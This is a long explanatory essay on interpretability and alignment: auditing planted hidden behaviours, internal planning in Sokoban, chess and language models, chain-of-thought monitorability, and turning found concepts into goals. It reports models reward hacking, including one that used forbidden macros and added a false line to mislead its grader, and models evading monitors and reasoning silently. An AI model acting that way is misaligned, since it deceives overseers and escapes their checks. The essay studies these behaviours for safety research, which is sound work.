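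One of the 14 behaviours is a conditional rule like system C's. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation, and no tool for reading activations helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested a condition to test, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the milder training.

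Good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and its autoencoder features pointed to the format of such problems. The investigator saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles. Most of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench are also closer to habits than goals. For example, one model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues. An investigator can therefore succeed on the benchmark by describing what a model does, without finding out what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

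### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

Almost all of this evidence comes from goals and habits that researchers deliberately trained into models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training may change only a small and easily read part of a model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this with evidence from AuditBench itself. Its method subtracts a model's original weights from its new ones and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, which was enough to isolate the planted behaviour. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread across many weights, and there would be no earlier version of the model without the goal to subtract.

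Planted goals also tend to come with a description. The model in the hidden-objective audit was trained on documents that named its biases, so a verbalizer could describe them in words the model had already learned. On AuditBench, models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples alone. A goal that emerged from reward might not match any phrase anyone has written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could have information in its activations that it can't put into words, and they don't know whether their method would detect it. In an audit exercise, the investigator also knows there is something to find, and the organisers can confirm the answer.

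Goals that researchers plant in a model can be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers also train the model to hide them. A goal that arose by itself might show in ordinary conversation, unless the system had a reason to hide it.

Researchers have also made a few findings in models where no one had planted anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Explanations of its activations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for the line,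 but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

The second case looks more like a goal, since the false line would be useful to a system that wanted a good grade, but it is a single episode. To show that the model generally wanted good grades, researchers would have to change what it believed the grader was checking and see whether its tricks changed to match. They would also have to see what it did when it believed nobody would grade the work. The family could run a similar test by telling the assistant that they will stop rating its plans and seeing whether it still looks for company for the father.

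## What would it take to find a system's plans?

Suppose the family is satisfied that the assistant wants the father to have company. The assistant could still pursue that goal badly. It might write to his old colleagues in his name, or cancel his Tuesday at the allotment to make room for a club. The family would like to know what the assistant will do before it acts, so they need to find its plan as well as its goal.

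### Telling a plan from a habit

An assistant that books a father's place at a lunch club, orders him a taxi and sends him a reminder may be following a plan, or each step may trigger the next out of habit. If it has a plan, a researcher should be able to find the taxi order represented in its activations while it is still booking the club. The assistant should also have represented at least one alternative, such as a lift from a neighbour, and rejected it because of what it predicted would happen. If the taxi firm closes the day before the trip, the represented steps should change when the assistant learns of the closure, rather than when the taxi fails to arrive. And if the researcher changes the represented taxi to a bus, the assistant should look up the bus timetable and tell the father to leave earlier.

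Reading a system's future steps from its internal state is not enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos takes no planning.

### A network that pushes boxes

Researchers have come closest to passing all these tests with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck there. One push can make a level impossible to solve long before this becomes obvious, so the game is popular for studying planning.

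The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it carries numbers forward from one moment to the next and can keep working on the same problem. In each of three layers it keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs through the layers three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, and it learned from rewards: a point for each box on a target, ten for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes, and it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen.

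The researchers guessed that the network might store two facts about each square: the direction in which the player will next move onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained a probe for each fact using only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. For comparison, they trained similar probes on the board itself.

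They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low if a probe either misses arrows or predicts arrows that aren't there. Most squares never have a box on them, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The table averages F1 over the five possible answers, which gives such a probe a low score.

| What the probe reads | Box pushes | Player's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Network's second layer, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
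| Network's second layer, nine squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| The board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| The board, nine squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The probes given only the board did much worse, so the network must have computed most of this information itself. For probes given the network's activations, adding the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, which suggests that the network stores each arrow at the square it belongs to. When the researchers drew the arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, often near the start of a game.

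Bush and colleagues also tested a different guess, that the network stores its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They looked for facts like "the move I will make in three steps", for up to ten steps ahead. Probes that read a whole layer did only slightly better at this than probes that read the board, so the network apparently has no such list. Researchers who had looked only for a list might have concluded that the network had no plan.

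### One small board

The board below is a smaller version of levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand. In it, @ is the player, A and B are boxes, 1 and 2 are targets, and # is a wall.

```
########
#..#####
#..#####
#@A1.B2#
#..#####
########
```

Pushing A right onto target 1 earns a point at once, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach B. Instead, the player has to walk round beneath A, push it up out of the way, go along the corridor and push B onto target 2. The player can then come back and push A down from above, then into place. The solution takes 17 moves.

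The next table is an idealised version of what the probes showed on such levels. Each arrow shows the direction in which the player will next move onto that square.

| Stage | A's square | Target 1 | Gap | B's square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | → | none | none | → |
| The path grows back from B | → | none | → | → |
| The path reaches the entrance | → | → | → | → |
| The plan changes | ↑ | → | → | → |

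In the third row the arrows conflict, because moving right onto A's square pushes A onto target 1, where the player now needs to walk. In the last row the player enters A's square from below, which pushes A up and leaves the corridor clear.

The path grows only a little at a time, so a longer corridor should take the network longer to work out. Bush and colleagues tested this by making the player stand still for up to five steps before its first move. Each step gave the network three more runs through its layers. With a corridor of two squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without any pause. With ten squares it needed a pause of two steps to do so, and with 14 squares it needed three. On ordinary levels, the decoded arrows predicted the player's later moves steadily better with longer pauses. During training, the arrows became readable over the same period in which the network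 began to benefit from pausing.

In five examples, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and each time the arrows changed to a route around it. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. These examples were illustrations on specially made levels, so we can't tell from them how often the plan changes in either case.

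To test whether the arrows guide the player, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short path, and the direction for a single arrow at the start of the long path. The player then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent with random directions. The same method sent a box along a longer route in 56 per cent of cases at the first layer and 81 per cent at the third. The researchers supplied only one arrow of the new route, and in their examples the network filled in the rest.

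### How a route grows and how the network drops it

Bush and colleagues could watch routes form, but they had not worked out how the weights produced them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this for another DRC network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, which makes 96 "channels", each a grid the size of the board. They could read many of these channels without probes. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

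The network updates each square from the three-by-three block around it, using the same weights everywhere. Some weights respond to the boxes, the player and the targets, and start a short piece of route beside each one. Other weights extend these pieces. If "right" is active on a square, one set of weights activates it on the square to the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another set activates it on the square to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. The weights for turns are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. When a piece growing from a box meets one growing from a target, the network has a complete route.

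Walls produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, so the squares leading to a dead end lose their arrows one after another. On a large board, a route from a target went up at a fork, turned and hit a wall. The negative values spread back towards the fork, and the other branch replaced the blocked one. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

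If two routes for the same box are possible, they compete, because each direction's channel suppresses the others at that square. Suppose that "down" has strength 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and that in each round each one's strength falls by half of the other's. They become 0.35 and 0.2, then 0.25 and 0.025, and in the third round "right" falls below zero and drops out. The real network also reinforces the winner so that it doesn't fade. Removing the weights that connected two directions left both routes active at once.

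In the eight-line agent, separate lines propose a plan, predict its outcome and score it. Here the same numbers serve all three purposes. A channel's values show where a box will go, the weights between channels encode how each push changes its position, and the strength of a route serves as a rough score. This score differs a little from the reward, which falls with each step, because the strengths do not reflect a route's length. Short routes usually win only because they connect sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-square route over the seven-square one.

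Taufeeque and colleagues say this makes the network a real example of an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, with a search and an objective of its own. They have shown the search in detail, but the objective is harder to locate because it is spread across the rules by which routes grow and compete.

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the network's 96 channels and found no clear meaning for the other 21. They counted 59 as carrying routes. Erasing what those channels held from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. To check the labels, they edited channels to make the player take a different next move. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than using probes (82.5 per cent). Editing the channels for the player's own movements worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared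 with 20.7 per cent for probes. The researchers think the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The labels also describe the channels only loosely. A simple formula based on the board and the future moves gave values that correlated with the channels' actual values at 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for the channels that combine several directions. The researchers can't say when the network will leave one box to work on another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. But they found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starts. They also used their findings to fix a fault on boards much larger than those in training, where long routes faded before they connected. Strengthening the weights that maintain these routes let the network solve a 40-by-40 level.

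### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program, normally combines a network with a search procedure that people wrote, but the network plays well even without that search. The network has no loop like the Sokoban player's, so any looking ahead has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one winning line, in which a player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that badly affected the network's answer. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the third move would land damaged the network's choice of first move much more than copying those for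 most other squares. They also found attention heads that carry information from that square to the square where the first move lands. Diogo Cruz identified more such heads in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

So the network represents a later move in advance, and that representation affects its current move. This shows less than the Sokoban result does, because Jenner and colleagues traced the correct line of moves but did not investigate how the network compares it with other lines.

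Leela also shows that a system can find a good plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. The network had still looked ahead normally in these puzzles. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. The winning line usually involved giving up a piece, and in most cases the network played a quiet move instead.

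The network's second output, which estimates who will win, favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7 per cent of them. They think the last layers had learned a general bias towards safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

The assistant might similarly work out that a walking group would suit the father best, but then book the lunch club because its last layers make the usual sort of booking more likely. A researcher who had found the walking group represented in the assistant's activations, and even shown by intervention that this representation affected the odds of booking it, would have predicted the wrong booking.

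### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a language model can plan beyond the next token, even though it writes one token at a time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model ended the line with "habit". When they activated "green" in their place, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

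Hanna and Ameisen used this result to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested very short plans. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". In Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, models with up to 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed, but they did much better when the researchers made the same kind of features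 five times as strong, so they apparently had the beginnings of the mechanism.

Couplets were harder, and the largest model found a perfect rhyme for about 60 per cent of 985 first lines. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it switched to that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so it did some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines it had written with and without steering, then had the steered model complete both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the earlier words in the steered lines had done little to prepare for that rhyme.

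The circuits suggest that this is because the model stores the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line and begins the second with little planning. Near the end of the second line, it retrieves the sound and produces a matching word. In a few couplets, however, the larger models represented a particular word slightly before producing it and began a phrase that led to it, such as "in the night".

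The ability also varied between models in other tests. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes could read the rhyme much better at the line break than at later positions in the second line, but only in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. These two models are about the same size, so size can't be the only thing that matters. A Gemma feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the break after the first line and inactive after the second, when no rhyme was due. The matching Llama feature responded to the rhyming words but not to the line break.

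### One search procedure or many?

People often imagine that a capable AI will have a general-purpose search, a single procedure that can look for a way to bring about any outcome the system can represent. Researchers who found this procedure could use it to read the system's plans on every subject, but if the system instead has a separate method for each kind of task, they would have to find each one.

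The Sokoban network has a real search procedure that is general within the game. Bush and colleagues found that it planned routes on boards with five or six boxes, though it was trained only on boards with four, and even on boards with the player removed. They also found preliminary signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a version of Pac-Man. But the procedure spreads arrows across a grid, starting from things that look like boxes and targets, so it couldn't be used on a different kind of problem. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

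Hanna and Ameisen found that a Qwen-3 model could plan in one task and not in another, and that it used different circuits to choose "an" and to complete a couplet. They think a model learns to plan for a task when the task is common enough, and affects its training error enough, to justify the capacity that planning uses. Ordinary training on text may also reduce the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", training supplies the correct "an" before the next word, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which may increase the pressure to plan.

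All of this evidence comes from small networks, and the most capable models of late 2026 are far more capable than these. They may have combined many local tricks into something more general, or they may just have more tricks. Researchers could test this by finding the part of a model that compares options in one task, disabling it, and checking whether the model also gets worse at planning a week, a proof and a train journey. If it got worse at all three but could still recall facts and write fluently, that would be evidence of shared machinery.

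### Plans that the system writes down

Modern agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and often keep a list of steps. When planning the father's week, the assistant might write that it will ring the club, check the bus and then ask him whether Thursday works. It would be convenient if we could find an agent's plans just by reading this text.

A plan that a model writes out has to pass the same tests as one in its activations. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers changed a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others, where the model must have reached its answer without relying on the written reasoning.

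A model can also reason in the opposite order from the steps it writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it that a user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives 4. Tracing the computation showed that the model had worked backward from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it. The written steps hid this backward planning, which is of the kind Hanna and Ameisen describe.

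More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models can solve more of the institute's hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute instructed models to break out of weakly secured simulated environments, newer models more often did so without alerting a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

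An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. If so, developers will get more of this ability whenever they build a better base model, whether or not they want it.

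A model that can plan a three-step errand silently, in its activations, may still write the plan down. It has good reason to on a long project, because the activations from one pass can't hold everything. Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments on mathematics are consistent with this. Written notes are therefore likely to show more of a plan that runs for weeks than of one that fits in a single reply. But a short plan can also do harm, such as a plan to leave something out of the notes.

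### When nobody knows what to look for

An assistant that looks after the father for a year will never have its whole plan in one set of activations. Part of the plan may be in a list it wrote in March, part in the diary, and part in a message asking the club to ring back. Each time the model runs, it reads some of these, works out what to do next and changes them. The plan may also depend on things the notes leave implicit. The assistant can act on an entry such as "try again after Easter" only because the model, on reading it, reconstructs what it had been trying to do.

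Researchers can also apply the editing test to such a system. They could change "lunch club" to "choir" in the March list, leave everything else alone, and see whether the assistant looks for a choir or restores the lunch club. If it restores the lunch club, it must be recovering the plan from somewhere else, perhaps the diary or a preference in its weights. They would then have to change several records together, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

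A deeper difficulty is that the family's assistant has no fixed list of moves. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could label every square with one of five answers by watching the rest of the game. The assistant can ring, write, wait, ask, pay or persuade, and each of these covers many different actions. Some steps in its plan may have no obvious name, such as letting the father grow bored enough to agree to the choir. A probe can only find steps that somebody has thought to label. Tools that turn activations into words avoid this problem, but their descriptions of future steps are as hard to check as their descriptions of goals.

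Hanna and Ameisen propose working backwards from a system's actions. If researchers can find a direction in the activations for a broad action such as "recommend the lunch club", they can trace which earlier features contributed to it, without listing possible plans beforehand. Hanna and Ameisen have not tried this on a long task, and tracing circuits in models with more than 8 billion weights is still rare.

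AI systems may be able to do some of the searching. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the web or the answers. Du and Chung divided the study by Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and agents that had to commit to a line of research and review it regularly recovered 8.3 of them on average. These agents were better at reading the network's future moves than at changing them, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. Other research systems built on similar models recovered 6 to 19 per cent of the findings, largely because they started by choosing unsuitable things to probe for.

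## Can a concept, once found, be made the system's goal?

Suppose researchers have found the assistant's concept of a life going well, and have checked that it tracks how the father's days actually go rather than his answers to the questionnaire. The family would now like the assistant to use that concept to plan his week. Several researchers have proposed ways to turn a found concept into a system's goal, but these proposals have not yet been carried out. The nearest experiments use a probe's reading of a concept as a reward in training, and one of them considerably reduced a model's false statements. The main difficulty is that a system that searches hard for plans with a high reading tends to find plans whose reading is higher than it should be.

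### Pointing the search at the concept

Wentworth calls the simplest proposal "Just Retarget the Search". *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* sets it out in three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever we want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Replace that process's current goal with the concept.

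Making a found concept the system's goal requires the AI to have concepts close enough to ours, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. It also requires a search process that works for any goal it is given. The search inside the Sokoban network does not meet this second requirement, because it can only plan how to push boxes onto targets.

If both assumptions hold, the method has a large advantage over the usual approach of trying to instil a goal through rewards, which leaves developers unsure which goal the system learned. They could write the goal in directly and would only have to decide what it should be. Wentworth thinks more elaborate schemes tend to move the difficulty elsewhere without removing it.

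The three steps are harder to carry out than they sound. Developers would probably have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, since there may be no single concept that matches it. They would also have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, so that it doesn't acquire a bad goal before they retarget it. Wentworth guesses that an AI is more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values", which would favour "do what we mean" over eudaimonia as a target. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

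### Will there be a search to point?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the systems we should worry about will contain such a search. Shah sees the idea that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Computing power also limits search, since a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in thinking of good plans to compare. If the assistant only thinks of lunch clubs and television for the father, a better standard for choosing between them won't lead it to suggest a choir.

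Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to try everything. A*, a standard route-finding method, decides which path to extend next by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance. Shah objected that the heuristic depends on the goal, so developers who replaced the goal would have to replace the heuristic too. Wentworth answered that a system can produce heuristics automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and this estimate works for any exit. The assistant could similarly ignore bus timetables at first, work out which activities would suit the father best, and then check which of them he can get to.

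The two were picturing different systems. Shah pictured an AI that is one large search for one fixed goal, in which training would build shortcuts for that goal into every part. Wentworth pictured a search routine that the AI uses repeatedly on smaller problems. For example, the assistant has to find a bus to get the father to his walking group, and it has to find the timetable to find the bus. Developers would change only the outermost goal, leaving the routine free to look for timetables. Shah agreed that a trained system could work like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it, but still expects real systems to be tuned to the tasks they trained on, with search playing a minor part.

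Wentworth's evidence for a general search comes from people. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting rules for an online forum and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all of these must be able to use the same abilities for very different goals. Wentworth adds that most people spend most of their time acting out of habit, so a person whose search had one permanent target would be quite unlike a normal human.

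Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about which positions win. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, that knowledge would be little help, and it would have to learn the new task almost from scratch. Similarly, an assistant trained on the family's ratings would have learned many ways to raise ratings but few ways to improve a life. After retargeting, it might really aim at eudaimonia but be rather bad at achieving it. Other commenters replied that a system general enough to be dangerous must be able to apply its skills to new goals, and that pursuing the right goal inefficiently could be good enough. Whether it is good enough depends on the competition, since a rival developer could leave its own system aimed at whatever it does best.

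Shah's other objection is that retargeting, unlike debate, gets no benefit from partial knowledge of a model's internals. In debate, a proposed safety method, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the debaters could only point to a few of each other's neurons, one might be able to show the judge that its opponent was thinking about making a pathogen. To retarget a model, researchers must find both the concept and the search, and know how they connect. Wentworth agreed that this and the existence of the search were their real points of disagreement. Shah's point about partial knowledge seems the more pressing of the two, because researchers can currently explain only a small part of a large model.

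### Giving flourishing a high value

Byrnes has described a plan that doesn't require anyone to find a search process. It is for model-based reinforcement learning, in which, as in the eight-line agent, a learned value function scores whatever the world model comes up with. Byrnes compares it to hearing the person you most admire declare that the moon is wonderful. You might start collecting moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, although nobody had told you to value either. Developers would try to produce a similar enthusiasm by editing the AI directly:

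1. Train the AI until its world model includes the human concept of flourishing.
2. Have it watch videos, and record which activations occur when someone says "human flourishing".
3. Study those activations further to check that they represent flourishing and not just the words.
4. Edit the value function to give them a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

Byrnes assumes that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. If flourishing makes up 40 per cent of the thought "Dad sings in a choir" and 5 per cent of "Dad watches television", the first thought scores 4 and the second scores 0.5.

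Byrnes chose flourishing partly because it is easier to find than an intention to help. An AI can learn about flourishing from stories about anyone. To find its activations for "I am being sincerely helpful", researchers would have to observe it while it was being sincerely helpful, but it would behave the same way if it had a hidden motive. This counts against Wentworth's guess that "do what we mean" would be the easier target. The AI may well have the concept of a user's intention, but a motive to serve it is harder to identify.

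Byrnes calls the plan mediocre for several reasons. With every other value at zero, the AI might not bother to recharge its battery. It could in principle work out that a charged battery helps people flourish, but real agents can't work everything out from scratch each time. Byrnes would therefore let the old values fade gradually while the AI learned to value whatever helps people flourish. But nothing in the code would distinguish these means from the end they serve. The assistant might come to value a full diary for its own sake, and prefer it to the father's flourishing.

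The timing is also delicate, as it was in the genie argument. The AI has to understand human flourishing before developers can edit the value attached to that concept, but they have to make the edit before the AI is able and willing to resist. Even if they get the timing right, "human flourishing" is a loose set of associations, and Byrnes can't predict what a powerful AI would do with it. The AI might, for example, stop people from altering themselves in ways that don't fit its idea of a human being.

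Byrnes thinks the AI wouldn't choose to convince itself that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, and the plan leads to a world in which people aren't flourishing. A reader replied that the same mechanism protects mistaken values. For example, someone who confuses peace with the absence of arguments will reject advice to have a necessary argument, because they judge the advice by that same mistaken idea of peace. Byrnes accepts that an AI could get stuck in this way too.

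Byrnes has since grown more doubtful. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two broad approaches to alignment, and Byrnes is "much more pessimistic" about the one that apparently includes this plan. The other is to design a reward function inspired by human social instincts. Finding concepts could still help with that, because developers might label the AI's concepts of human emotions and reward it when it thinks of someone as pleased. They would then be using the concepts to help train the AI's values over time, instead of installing a finished goal all at once.

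### Keeping only the world model

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis suggests that developers who can read a system's world model could fine-tune the system to aim more precisely at what they want, or retarget its search, perhaps without finding the search process. Ruthenis's more drastic option is to discard everything except the world model, then either train a new policy on top of it or write a general search procedure by hand. In the eight-line agent, developers would keep `update_world_model` and `predict`, and replace `propose_plans` and `value`. The new parts would aim at flourishing from the start, so an old preference for approval could not survive in them.

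This option needs a world model that developers can decipher and detach. Ruthenis's argument about a common format is a reason to think they could decipher it, but a language model has no obvious boundary between its world model and the rest. A detached world model would also stop learning. Ruthenis thinks developers could add a way to update it, perhaps using what it already represents about how to learn. If all else failed, they could study it for discoveries without letting it choose anything.

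Ruthenis also describes the most literal version of "do what we mean". An AI has to translate an order into its own concepts before acting on it, and developers would control that translation. If they could read the AI's world model, they would already have a method for translating between its concepts and ours, and they could build that method into the AI. This would reverse the map from the pointers problem, turning the family's word "happier" into the AI's variables for how the father's life is going.

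Two problems would remain even after a good translation. First, the word "happier" has several senses, and to choose the right one, the system needs to know about the person who wrote it as well as how to match concepts. Second, the planner has to adopt the translated order as its goal. Ruthenis adds that serving an order-giver's intentions is potentially dangerous, for example if the order-giver means harm.

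### The best of a thousand plans

Under any of these proposals, the system chooses plans according to an internal score of how good each one is, which we can call the readout. The readout will contain errors, so a system that picks the plan with the highest readout will favour plans whose readouts are much too high.

We can work out how much this matters in a simple case. Let *V* be how much better a plan for the father's week really is than the average plan, and let *X* be the error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

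```
R = V + X                                        the readout
E[V | R] = R × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))        true value to expect, given R
         = R / 2
```

The readout has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The plan with the highest readout out of 1,000 will therefore have a readout of about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, and its true value will be about half of that, 2.3.

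| Plans compared | Highest readout | True value of that plan | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The plan's readout is twice its true value, but comparing more plans still helps the father. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call cases like the one in the table "benign". The correlation between readout and true value shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring plans, but their average true value keeps rising.

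Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the true value. If the true value *V* has variance *a*, the error *X* has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the expected true value is the readout multiplied by (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). They prove that true value keeps rising with the readout when *a* is greater than *b*. Otherwise it can fall. Suppose *V* has variance 1, and the error has a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with true value, because flattering plans look good and leave the father worse off. The readout's variance is still 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, so the best of 1,000 plans still has a readout of about 4.6. But the multiplier is now −0.25, so that plan's expected true value is about −1.1, which is worse than that of a plan picked at random.

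The result also depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are much more common than in a normal one. Suppose the likelihood of a large error falls only with the fourth power of its size. A plan with a readout of 20 might then be an average plan with an error of 20, or a plan worth 2 with an error of 18. An error of 18 is about one and a half times as likely as an error of 20, but plans worth 2 are only about a seventh as common as average ones, so the plan is probably close to average. Its expected true value is about 0.2. For a readout of 40, it is about 0.1, so beyond a certain point, a higher readout means a lower expected true value.

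Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the readout's error is independent of a plan's true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than true value's, then as the readout threshold for selecting plans keeps rising, the average true value of the selected plans approaches the average for all plans, and the gain from selection shrinks to zero. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, the selected plans' average true value rises without limit.

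They also showed that heavy tails can defeat the usual penalty for departing from the original model. A model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and once produce an output that the reward model scores at 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 10, though it had hardly changed and was no more useful.

This may not describe today's systems. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked light-tailed, especially on 16,000 ordinary outputs from a chat model. They warn that later reward models could be different, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value. If errors do depend on true value, selecting for the readout can reduce true value instead of merely failing to increase it. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and selection drives true value to its minimum. *On Goodhart's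 law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes a case in which true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, with only its tails differing. Checking a probe's average accuracy on ordinary plans would not reveal the problem.

Combining several readouts can help, as Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest. If the assistant averaged four readouts with independent normal errors, the error's variance would fall from 1 to 0.25. The top-scoring plan of 1,000 would then have a reading of about 3.6 and a true value of about 2.9, up from a true value of 2.3 with one readout. But if four probes were trained on the same family's ratings, the same flattery would inflate all four readings, and averaging them would gain very little. Searching less would also be sensible. For example, the assistant could compare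 20 plans and show the family the best few.

### When the concept shifts

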